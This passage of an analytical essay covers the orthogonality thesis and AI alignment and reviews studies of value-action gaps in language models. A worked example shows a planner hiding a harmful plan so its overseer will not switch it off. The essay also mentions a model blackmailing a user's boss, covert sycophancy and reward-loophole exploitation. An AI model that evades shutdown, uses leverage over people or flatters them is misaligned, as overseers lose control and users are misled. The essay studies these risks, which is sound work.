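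A simpler explanation is that people decide what would be a decent contribution to a good cause, and few households can spare a hundred times as much for a larger one. Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued in 1992 that respondents to such surveys are buying the moral satisfaction of having helped. The wording may also have misled people. The survey told them that 2,000 birds were much less than 1% of the population and that 200,000 were about 2%, so anyone who thought in percentages would have seen all three numbers as small.

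The surveys also differ in their results. Richard Carson, an economist who defends the method, reviewed more than thirty of these tests in 1997 and reported that in most of them people were willing to pay more for a larger benefit. But people can pass such a test without offering much more. If the third group had offered $120 instead of $88, the difference might well have been statistically significant, yet the payment would have risen by only half for a hundred times as many birds. The surveys give good reason to think that feeling and generosity respond weakly to numbers, but they don't measure how much weaker people's desires are than their considered judgements. To measure that, researchers would have to ask the same people about both.

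### How far does a changed intention change behaviour?

Most of the drunkard's trouble comes after he has judged that he ought to stay sober, wanted to, and resolved to do it. Psychologists have measured this last step, from resolving to acting, much more thoroughly than the earlier ones. People who intend to exercise are more likely to do it, but this doesn't show that the intention causes the exercise, because people who already exercise also tend to intend to continue. To test the effect of intentions, researchers need to change them and see whether behaviour changes too.

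In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had tried to strengthen people's intentions, for example by giving half the participants a persuasive message. On average, the experiments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ, and changed behaviour by 0.36. The average person who received the message had a stronger intention than about 75% of those who didn't, but did better in practice than only about 64% of them. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

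The difference between what people intend and what they do is larger for exercise. Ryan Rhodes and Leila Dickau reviewed 11 experiments in 2012 and found that messages which strengthened people's intentions to exercise by 0.45 standard deviations increased how much they exercised by only 0.15 standard deviations.

These results show that changing people's intentions changes what they do, but behaviour changes considerably less than intentions do. In an earlier review, Sheeran found that typically 47% of people who intended to do something for their health, such as exercising or going for cancer screening, didn't do it. Very few people who had no such intention did it.

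Not every failure to act on an intention is weakness of will. Someone who intends to go for a run may twist her ankle, forget, or sensibly change her mind when it snows. On Davidson's definition, she is akratic only if she stays on the sofa while believing that she is free to run and judging that running would be better. Experimenters don't usually ask people what they were thinking at the time. Webb and Sheeran found that changing an intention had less effect on behaviour when people had little control over it and when they had the chance to form a habit. Lack of control isn't akrasia, but habit seems closer to the case of the drunkard.

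People are more likely to carry out their intentions if they decide exactly when they will act. Peter Gollwitzer calls such a decision an *implementation intention*. It takes the form "If it is six o'clock on Tuesday, I will put on my running shoes." In 2006 he and Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that such plans improved people's success by 0.65 standard deviations. In 2024 they and Olivia Listrom reviewed 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on what the researchers measured.

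A plan like this gives people no new reason to run and probably doesn't much increase their desire to. If it still works, many of the people who failed without a plan must have wanted to run enough but missed the moment or couldn't get started. Locke's drunkard doesn't forget his resolution, since he is still thinking about his health on the way to the tavern. But his thirst comes at the same hour every day, so he could at least decide in the morning where else to go when it comes.

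## Would an AI that understands what is good pursue it?

The drunkard who breaks his resolution did want to stay sober, but an artificial agent might know exactly what people value and have no inclination to bring it about. Nothing forces its designers to connect its knowledge to its motives. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the general claim as the *orthogonality thesis*, the thesis that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.

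Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could be very intelligent in this sense and still spend its time counting the grains of sand on an island or making as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which agents are possible. Bostrom adds that it doesn't imply that designers could easily give a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human, whatever goal they choose.

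Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue for the orthogonality thesis in *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family will work out how to make them efficiently, even though cubes are boring. In a different mind, the same calculations could control action directly, and that mind would make cubes for no further reason. It might also be better than any human at working out which action is morally best. It "could ace a written exam on ethics", but its answers would not affect what it did.

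This argument assumes that planning ability can serve one aim as well as another. Armstrong's defence of a narrower version of the thesis, *General Purpose Intelligence*, starts from AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal agent that no real computer could run. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that engineers can train real systems to excel at maximising almost any reward function, including pointless ones. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to move in circles forever because that collects points. Dung infers that the reward function determines the system's final goal. This does not follow, since a trained policy may have acquired some other tendency, but the programs do show great skill in serving a worthless end. Dung leaves open whether such varied rewards could also produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

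### The genie that knows

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argued in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", that an AI could understand what its makers meant without pursuing it. He was answering the common reply that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would be clever enough to know what its makers meant. In a passage that Barnett (2023) quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Bensinger says that programmers write an AI's goals before they fully understand human values. What they wrote still causes its behaviour "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values." They can't avoid this problem by telling the AI to adopt better goals once it understands them, because they would have to write that instruction into the program too, and might describe "better" slightly wrongly.

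In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a person in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The person has a device that can make outcomes happen, and asks it to get the mother as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

Suppose we replace Yudkowsky's device, which understands nothing, with a planning program that understands people very well. The program chooses whichever plan gives the higher value of *U*, the distance in metres between the mother and the centre of the building one minute from now. It also has a model, *H*, which predicts how good her son would judge each outcome, from −100 to 100. At first *H* is rough and reflects little more than people's liking for quick rescues, but later it becomes accurate.

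| Plan | U (metres) | H when rough | H when accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firefighter carries her down the stairs | 40 | 60 | 95 |
| The gas main explodes | 150 | 70 | −100 |

The planner chooses the explosion because 150 is more than 40. When H improves, the planner's prediction of what the son wants reverses, but its choice stays the same because the comparison doesn't use H.

Improving H does matter if U refers to it. Suppose the designers make the planner maximise metres plus H. With the rough H, the explosion still scores higher than the stairs, by 220 to 100. With the accurate H, the stairs score higher, by 135 to 50. H also needs enough weight. If the designers multiply it by *w*, the stairs score higher only if 40 + 95*w* is more than 150 − 100*w*, which requires *w* to be above about 0.56 (110 ÷ 195).

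H can also affect the choice without being part of U, if knowing what people value helps the planner to gain distance. Suppose the son can switch the planner off, which would leave his mother where she is, at 0 metres. With the accurate H, the planner can predict that he will do this if he learns about the explosion. If it puts the chance at 90%, the explosion is worth only 15 metres on average (0.1 × 150), so the planner chooses the stairs and seems to care about her. But if it can use H to work out that hiding the plan would reduce the chance to 20%, the explosion is worth 120 metres (0.8 × 150), so the planner hides the plan and chooses the explosion.

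Locke's scholar is in a similar position. A better estimate of the wine's pleasures wouldn't move him either.

### Would judging something good be enough?

The planner knows what the son would call good, but that doesn't mean it judges anything good itself. Motivational internalism concerns only an agent's own sincere judgements, so it doesn't apply to H. Anyone who uses internalism against the orthogonality thesis has to argue that a superintelligence would make value judgements of its own.

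Dung discusses an argument that Olle Häggström set out in 2018. If objective moral truths exist and can be known, a superintelligence would presumably know them. If internalism is also true, it would be motivated to act on them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks that people who believe in objective moral truths are less likely to be internalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

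Bostrom answers that an agent could have other standing desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs make it want. In the example, most forms of internalism would guarantee at most that H has some weight. If that weight were 0.3, the planner would be somewhat drawn to the stairs but would still blow up the building.

Bostrom also argues that an agent could be brilliant at finding means to its ends but lack what it needs to grasp moral truths fully. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still plan very well. So even if a fully rational agent would be moved by what is good, a powerful AI might not be rational in that sense.

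Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a superintelligence calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing wrong, but that conclusion does nothing to stop the superintelligence. "This is not comforting," Dung writes. Only a causal claim about what minds come to care about as they learn could offer any comfort.

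Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that since people can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, a superintelligence should be able to as well, and it would see that making paperclips isn't. They also think that the usual argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the argument still holds despite this objection. Dung agrees that a superintelligence could reconsider its goal but says it might have no motive to change it, since giving up the goal of making paperclips would normally mean fewer paperclips.

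But people do change their deepest goals. Dung answers that nobody gives up the basic drives to eat and breathe, and that AI systems may differ from people. A simpler explanation may be that people have many aims and can criticise one in light of another, as when a man leaves a job he loves because he never sees his children. An agent with a single aim has no other aim by which to criticise it. This helps to explain why a paperclip maximiser wouldn't reform, but it gives less reason for pessimism about an AI with many aims, some of them human.

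The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that systems may learn to respond to what matters morally as part of learning to respond to the world in general. Dung objects that this gives them moral understanding but not motivation. But Railton writes of being "appropriately responsive", which seems to mean more than being able to answer moral questions correctly. Whether moral responsiveness and general learning go together depends on how particular systems develop, and language models are the most developed so far.

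### Can people now write down what they want?

In the example, somebody had to specify U, and the mother's distance from the building was a bad choice. Adding restrictions doesn't help much. If the user forbids explosions, Yudkowsky's device lets her fall from a window and break her neck. He concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human morality.

Barnett argued in 2023 that language models had made this problem much easier. He distinguished three things an AI might do: *understand* human values, which everyone expected of a superintelligence; give people a usable way to find out how good any outcome is, which he called *value identification*; and *care* about human values. Understanding is not enough for value identification, because an AI that understands may lie or say nothing. But OpenAI's GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions, and Barnett expected that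 people could soon use a successor as a "human value function" about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. Designers could then use H as U. He thought Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should therefore become more optimistic about *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people want.

In a preface added to his story in 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that it was about the complexity of what people would need to make a superintelligence want, and never about what a superintelligence could predict. This doesn't quite answer Barnett's point, since Barnett had agreed that MIRI expected superintelligences to understand human values. Barnett also had good evidence that MIRI thought specifying those values would be hard. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", and in a 2017 talk he treated finding the right objective and getting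 an AI to pursue it as separate problems. Bensinger has since admitted that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to become so good at language so early.

The timing matters because a good H that arrived only with a superintelligence would come too late to help anyone design it. Still, an H as reliable as an ordinary person may not be reliable enough for a planner to maximise. Suppose H misjudges one plan in a thousand. Someone who asks it about a few plans will rarely be misled. But a planner that searches 10,000 plans for the highest score will meet about ten that H misjudges, and if H wildly overrates one of them, the planner will choose it.

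Barnett never claimed that GPT-4 cared about human values. A year later he put more emphasis on behaviour, pointing out that language models usually follow instructions as the user meant them rather than disastrously literally. This is better evidence than exam answers because it concerns what the models do. But the user's wishes, the model's training and the easiest course of action usually all favour the same response, so such cases reveal little about what a model would do if the three conflicted.

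### Does learning human concepts first make a difference?

Language models learn a great deal about morality before developers train them to be helpful. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, tested this with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that detect a concept from a network's internal activity, using one for each of six moral categories, including care, fairness and loyalty. Each probe picks out a direction in the space of the network's possible states. The average similarity between these directions was 0.26, where 1 would mean that the network had a single concept of "moral" and 0 that the six were unrelated. For a matched set of non-moral concepts, it was 0.013. The models therefore represent the six categories as distinct but related, and they come to do so early in *pre-training*, the stage in which they learn to predict text.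 But a probe can detect information that the network never uses to make decisions.

In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares AI training with human evolution. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. A language model, by contrast, already has a concept of honesty when developers start rewarding it for being honest. Carlsmith grants that the model could have this concept without being motivated by it, but he thinks that having it before the rewards begin makes it more likely to shape the model's motives.

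He still finds it plausible that AI systems will have strange motives. He thinks this is most dangerous in an AI that pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can, because even a small error in its goal may be disastrous. He would prefer AIs whose motives are mainly about actions. Such an AI would reject any plan that involves lying or breaking the law. In the burning building, it would refuse to set off the gas main however many metres this gained.

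The fall from the window shows why this might fail. A planner that still wants distance will tend to find some harmful plan that its prohibitions don't cover. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously, especially for an AI with very many ways of getting what it wants, so he also wants people to limit its options. He thinks less capable systems could be safe enough to help with alignment research, much as an image classifier can be useful despite making some mistakes no human would. But he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange motives to restrain AIs smarter than people.

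### Do language models join knowledge and values?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. They learn from texts that mostly express values their readers accept. When a model continues the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it is far more likely to produce "morally wrong" than "OK". It therefore selects words that are factually plausible and morally acceptable without needing a separate list of values. If someone asked it to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, he thinks it would never suggest using people as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

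But the sentence about killing shows only that the model has learned what people say. The most plausible continuation of a murderer's speech in a crime novel may be a threat, and a model that predicts text well must be able to write one. Heylighen himself says that a model's answers can imply inconsistent values, depending on the prompt. He also accepts that users can get round its safeguards, and that a model trying to save a user's job might blackmail the user's boss. That makes it hard to believe that the chance of a monstrous suggestion is zero.

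Heylighen argues more generally that no real intelligence could keep knowledge and values apart. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess could go in roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways (30⁶⁰), more than any computer could check. The real world offers even more possibilities, so an intelligent agent must ignore nearly all of them, and he thinks it needs values to judge what is relevant.

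Chess programs nevertheless beat the best human players by concentrating on promising moves, judged only by whether they help win the game. Similarly, a cube-maker would need a good sense of what matters for making cubes, but it wouldn't need to care about human life. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, which would include both a preference for making cubes and a concern for human life. His argument shows that an intelligent agent needs some systematic preferences, but it doesn't show that the agent needs ours.

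Bostrom's thesis is also about possible agents, so it could be true even if every existing language model were kind. But Heylighen is right that these models don't obviously resemble the planner. The planner stores H in one place and maximises U in another, whereas a language model uses a single network both to recognise what people approve of and to choose its next words. Asking which function such a system maximises may therefore be misleading, and it makes more sense to ask when and how strongly its knowledge of what is good affects its choices. Training can change that influence. Heylighen warns that forcing a model to maximise one measure would encourage it to exploit loopholes, and developers do train language models with rewards.

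### Pointing a machine at what it already understands

If understanding doesn't produce motivation by itself, developers could try to connect the two deliberately. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called it a fallacy to imagine that a superhuman machine asked to fix climate change would fail to understand that this didn't mean eliminating humans. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (2023) responds that the machine could understand this and eliminate humans anyway. It proposes that developers pause training once a system understands human values and before it becomes dangerous, then use that understanding to define its goals. This depends on the system's abilities growing predictably enough for developers to know when to pause.

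In one method that is already common, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. A fairly small number of ratings can change behaviour widely, apparently because the model already has the concepts the raters use. Another method is to build an agent around a language model and state its goals in English, so that the model's knowledge of the words fills in the details. According to the essay, ratings are not promising on their own. The second method still requires somebody to choose the words well.

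Steven Byrnes has proposed a more direct method for a future AI with a *critic*, a component that scores the plans the AI considers. Developers would get the AI to think about human flourishing. They would record which units in its network became active and strengthen the connections from those units to the critic. Plans that involved human flourishing would then score highly. Locke hoped that repeated contemplation would give the drunkard a relish for sobriety, and Byrnes's method would produce a similar change by adjusting the network's connections.

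However, a plan might activate those units without making anybody flourish, perhaps by producing convincing pictures of happy people. The essay describes the resulting alignment as loose and leaves open whether it would last as the system kept learning. If the goal refers to the system's current concept of flourishing, it will shift whenever further learning changes that concept. If developers instead freeze a copy of the concept, the goal will stay fixed, along with any mistakes in the copy.

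## Do language models act on what they judge best?

Researchers can ask a language model to evaluate options, have the same model choose among them, and compare the results. Some ask the model which values it endorses, then give it choices that involve those values. Others give it a game with a calculable best move and check whether it plays the move it has worked out.

### Endorsing a value and choosing by it

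Social scientists use *value-action gap* for a mismatch between the values people state and what they do. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tests language models for this gap, using a method called ValueActionLens. The test places 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as equality, creativity and social power, in 132 settings, made by combining 12 countries with 11 topics such as health and religion. In one task, a model rated how far it agreed with a value in a given setting. In the other, it chose between an action written to express the value and one written to go against it. GPT-4o-mini, for example, disagreed with social power in the setting of health in Nigeria, but picked the action that expressed it.

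The researchers scored the match between the two tasks from 0 to 1. Of the seven models, GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.564, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored lowest, at 0.179. GPT-4o-mini's ratings and choices conflicted in just 1,144 of 7,392 comparisons (132 × 56), or 15%, so they agreed far more often than its score suggests. The score is lower because, as the researchers coded the answers, it leaves out every case in which the model endorsed a value and picked the matching action, and those seem to have been the great majority.

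GPT-4o-mini's stated values and chosen actions did not match in 1,144 cases. In 729 of these, it rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed that value. Only the other 415 resemble Locke's scholar, who acknowledges a good but does not pursue it.

Each of these choices concerned a single value, but real decisions usually involve several. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, built a test called VALACT-15K from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote possible responses to each request, each meant to express one of ten broad values from Schwartz's theory, and the researchers arranged these into 15,000 four-option questions. In one request, a separated mother complains that her son's father is taking the boy to his new partner's house to play on a bouncy castle without consulting her. She could insist on her right as a parent to be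 consulted, propose a meeting to clarify what they had agreed, focus on the boy's enjoyment, or remind the father of their family traditions.

Ten models took the test, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3, as did 55 Americans, who each answered about 110 of the questions. The researchers kept the 47 people who passed attention checks. Models and people also filled in a standard questionnaire, rating how much they resembled short descriptions of people with different values. The researchers then compared how highly each person or model scored a value on the questionnaire with how often they chose it on the test. The correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

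Each of these correlations compares only ten pairs of numbers, one for each value, so the difference between models and people means little. Noise also lowers the human figure, since people gave the same answer only 69% of the time when asked the same question twice in one session.

Another of the study's results suggests a different explanation for the gap. On average, people and models made almost identical choices, with a correlation of 0.99, and their questionnaire answers correlated at 0.91. So both departed from their questionnaires in nearly the same direction. This is probably because some of the options were better advice, since it would be a strange coincidence if people and models shared the same weakness of will. A mother who cares about tradition can still think that a meeting would work better than a lecture on family customs, and if she proposes a meeting, she is acting on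 her judgement.

Huang and colleagues also gave four of the models a value to follow. When told to pick the option that best expressed the value, the models were right 88.7% of the time on average. When told to answer as a person who strongly held the value, they picked that option less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, 3.9% on average and 6.6% for achievement. The researchers call this role-play resistance and describe it as knowing but not being willing to do. But someone who cares a great deal about achievement doesn't choose the ambitious option every time, so some of these apparent errors may be good portrayals. The researchers also report larger drops, of up to 10%, on the questions a model had first answered correctly, but its score on those questions started at 100% and could only fall.

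### Advice written with and without reasoning

People mostly use language models to write replies, not to pick from lists, so *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) examined the advice that models write. Its test, VALDI, contains 4,941 dilemmas. For each dilemma, the model marks each of Schwartz's ten values as something to encourage, discourage or treat neutrally when advising the person facing it. Separately, the model writes two replies, one straight away and one after setting out four steps of reasoning. Two other language models then identify the values that each reply encourages or discourages. Their agreement with human readers was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

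The researchers ran the full test on GPT-4o and a tenth of it on three other models. The table compares all four on the same 500 dilemmas. A score of 1 would mean that the values in the replies always matched the model's own marks.

| Model | Replying at once | Reasoning first | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
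| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Every model beat the random baseline, though three of the four matched their marks less well after reasoning. The differences are probably not due to chance, but they are small. If moving one value from "encourage" to "neutral" counts as one step, GPT-4o's replies over the full set of dilemmas were on average 3.4 steps from its marks, out of a possible 20, when it answered at once and 3.6 steps when it reasoned first.

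Rakshit and colleagues call this *pseudo-deliberation*, meaning reasoning that appeals to the right values but leads to a reply that doesn't follow them. They found that GPT-4o often mentioned achievement, power or stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its reply. It more often kept security and concern for everyone's welfare. They suspect that training has taught the model to keep its replies socially acceptable.

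That may be right, but dropping a consideration after weighing it is also what deliberation is for. If someone asks whether to turn down a promotion to look after a sick parent, a model that reasons well will consider ambition but may still give good advice that leaves it out. The marks are also a doubtful standard, because the model gave them without first working through the dilemma. If reasoning improves its view, its reply *should* move away from them. To find out whether reasoning makes a model depart from its own judgement, the researchers would have to ask for the marks again after it had reasoned.

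### Does the model have a ranking to act on?

All these tests assume that a model has definite priorities. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) checked how much the measured gap depends on that assumption. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in pairs, and ranked the values by how often the models chose each one. They then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 detailed dilemmas and calculated how well the two rankings matched.

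When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick one side every time, the correlation between its ranking of values in the abstract and the ranking implied by its choices in dilemmas was only about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal" or "it depends" in the abstract comparisons and those answers were left out of the ranking. Its choices in the dilemmas were the same in both cases, so much of the apparent gap came from making it rank values that it would otherwise have declined to rank.

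When the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Many models now gave so few definite answers that there was hardly anything left to rank, so the drop doesn't show that the gap had come back. The figure of 0.7 has a weakness too, because the researchers dropped the comparisons on which the model had no firm view and so kept the ones on which it was most likely to be consistent.

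"It depends" is a sensible answer to whether privacy matters more than truthfulness, and a ranking of sixteen values rarely settles what to do when a dilemma involves five of them. Like Davidson's "all things considered" judgement, the ranking stops short of an outright conclusion about how to act. This may be why putting a model's own ranking in its instructions before it faced the dilemmas didn't reliably bring its choices closer to that ranking. Claude models' choices matched their rankings less well afterwards.

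A model may also have more than one ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models who should die when a runaway car must hit one of two people. The small model GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but also the old woman rather than the athlete. They showed that random noise around a single ranking could not explain all such inconsistencies, and they could often predict a model's choices better by assuming that it switches between several rankings, each internally consistent.

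A model that switches between rankings of its values could show a value-action gap even if it always acts on its judgement. Suppose a model ranks privacy above truthfulness in 60% of its answers and below it in 40%, and always chooses by the ranking it is using at the time. If a researcher asks about its values in one conversation and observes its choice in another, the two will conflict 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). But multiple rankings don't necessarily reflect different sets of values. Some models also seemed to have multiple rankings when Chawla and colleagues asked them which of two American cities had more people, and those rankings may just reflect different mistakes.

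### Choosing a task and then having to do it

The choices in VALACT-15K and in Mahajan's dilemmas are hypothetical, so the models never have to act on them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue that such answers are still stated preferences, and that a preference is *revealed* only when the model has to carry out what it chooses. They gave 20 models pairs of tasks and required each model to start immediately on the task it picked.

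In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, such as writing crossword clues, even when the two kinds of task needed about the same amount of text. This tendency was stronger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and nearly all preferred abstract, reflective ones. The researchers had designed these questions to elicit the kind of text models write when told to write whatever they like.

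Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers put the effect at 310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. They call this aversion covert sycophancy, since a helpful and honest assistant would not have it.

This could be a gap between what models judge best and what they choose, but Wang and colleagues didn't ask the models which question they ought to answer. A model might avoid an awkward question because it judges that it could answer another one better. It is also unclear what the models have at stake. Economists make people live with their choices to give them a reason to choose carefully. Someone who chooses to convert 40 temperatures faces a dull half-hour, but nobody knows whether a longer dull task is any worse for a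 model. Requiring models to do the tasks they choose does make each choice a real action rather than a prediction about one.

### Working out the best move and making another

Games are useful here because researchers can calculate the best move. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* describes a room of coloured buttons, each paying out random amounts around its own average. The player has 50 presses and wants the highest total, so it must use some of them to find out which buttons are good. One standard method scores each button by adding its average payout so far to a bonus that shrinks as the player presses that button more. Suppose red has averaged 0.5 and has a bonus of 0.1, while green has averaged 0.3 and has a bonus of 0.5 because the player has hardly tried it. The player should press green, which scores 0.8 against red's 0.6.

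Gemma 2 27B, a medium-sized open model from Google, worked out these scores in writing before each press and identified the right button 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of these cases it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried, which the researchers call a greedy choice. By their definitions, a greedy choice can differ from the best one only when the best button is untried, so more often than not the model worked out that it should try a new button and then pressed a familiar one.

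This is closer to akrasia than anything in the studies of values, because the model writes down a judgement about its next action just before acting against it. The patients in Iowa who kept choosing from decks they knew were bad did something similar. But the model was calculating scores by a method it had been given, and may not have judged the new button better in any sense beyond that, just as a student can work out what a formula recommends without being convinced by it.

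Another experiment suggests that the problem was specific to exploring. When the game began with one try of every button, Gemma 2 27B played almost as well as the standard method, so it could choose sensibly among options it had seen. The smallest model the researchers tested, Gemma 2 2B, tended to press whichever button appeared most often in the record of the game, even if that button gave low rewards. The researchers suspect that this comes from learning to predict text, which rewards a model for continuing a pattern, in which case it is more like a habit than a preference.

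They then trained the 2B model and a 9B model with reinforcement learning, using the payouts from the games as rewards for the models' own reasoning and choices. Both models' results moved closer to perfect play. The 2B model's coverage, the share of buttons it tried at least once, rose by 12%. When one button had appeared only a few extra times in the record, the model chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%. When training also gave an extra point for trying each new button, coverage rose from 50% to 70%.

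The researchers describe this as narrowing the gap between knowing and doing. But their main results measure how well the models played and how much they explored, and a model could improve at both by reasoning better, without following its reasoning more closely. The figures of 87% and 21% also come from the 27B model, which the researchers didn't train.

### Telling a mistaken belief from a failure to act on it

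Someone who walks into a wall may not have seen it, may have wanted to hit it, or may have seen it and walked on anyway. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in a language model. They recorded 3,194 moves by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as it navigated a grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

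To estimate what the model took its situation to be, they trained probes on its internal activity. The probes gave a probability for each possible situation, meaning where the model was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate how much the model valued each situation, they worked backwards from its moves, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. Call this value *g*, and let *T(s, a)* be the situation that move *a* leads to from situation *s*. The *regret* of a move is then

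ρ(s, a) = max<sub>a′</sub> g(T(s, a′)) − g(T(s, a))

which is the value of the best situation the model could have moved to, minus the value of the one it did move to.

Since the model may be unsure where it is, the researchers averaged the regret over the possible situations, weighted by their probabilities. They split this average, Δ, into two parts, Δ = R + I. *R*, the belief-action gap, is how much worse the move was than the best single move given what the model believed. *I* is how much more the model could have gained by knowing its situation for certain.

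Suppose the model's activity suggests an 80% chance that it is at position X and a 20% chance that it is at Y, and that its possible moves have these values:

| Move | Value if at X | Value if at Y | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Up | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

If the model goes up, R is 1.2, because going right had an expected value of 2.4 and going up had one of 1.2. If it had known its position, it could have gone right at X and up at Y, for an expected value of 2.8 (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2). So I is 0.4 (2.8 − 2.4), and Δ, the sum of R and I, is 1.6. Only R measures the model's failure to act on what it believed.

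Okcu and colleagues compared the model's moves without reasoning to its moves after reasoning. *R* fell by 43%, from 0.467 to 0.268, but *I* rose from 0.214 to 0.314, so Δ fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its apparent beliefs and values better, even though the beliefs decoded by the probes were less definite. In situations that were not in the probes' training data, the probes identified the exact square 35% of the time before the model reasoned and only 13% afterwards. This may mean that the model had become less sure of its position, or just that its position had become harder to read from its activity.

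R depends on the estimate of *g*, which was poor. The inferred values predicted 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, while guessing among the four moves would be right 25% of the time. The researchers also estimated *g* separately for the two conditions, so the two figures for R are not strictly in the same units. Since *g* comes from the model's own moves, R measures whether a move fits the model's usual pattern, and an agent that consistently did what it judged worse would still have a small R.

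Some of the model's mistakes are easier to interpret. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still tried to move in that direction. The researchers also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned. It switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases it answered all six questions about its current situation correctly both before and after the switch. In those 66 cases, it wasn't misreading the grid in any way the questions could detect. It may still have planned badly, since knowing where the walls are doesn't guarantee choosing the right path.

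### Does reasoning help?

Rakshit and colleagues found that reasoning usually made models less consistent, while Okcu and colleagues found that it made one model more consistent. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* also reports a benefit from reasoning. When given ten buttons, the Gemma models tried only a quarter of them if they answered directly, but the two larger models tried about 65% if they reasoned first.

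The results conflict less than they seem to. In the games, a model that does the calculation will usually choose better. In VALDI there is no correct reply, and the researchers compared the model's advice with marks it had given before reasoning. Okcu and colleagues compared each move with beliefs they read from the model's activity at the end of its reasoning, just before it moved. Reasoning can easily bring a model's action closer to its final view and further from its initial one.

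Okcu and colleagues also have direct evidence that written reasoning affects what a model does. Partway through gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, they added a sentence claiming that its second-choice move was the right one. The model switched to that move every time when it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when it had given its first choice at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed its choice less than 10% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile with those for Gemma 2, which ignored its own correct calculations. The difference may be partly because OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason before answering, while Gemma 2 is an older model that reasons at length only when told to.

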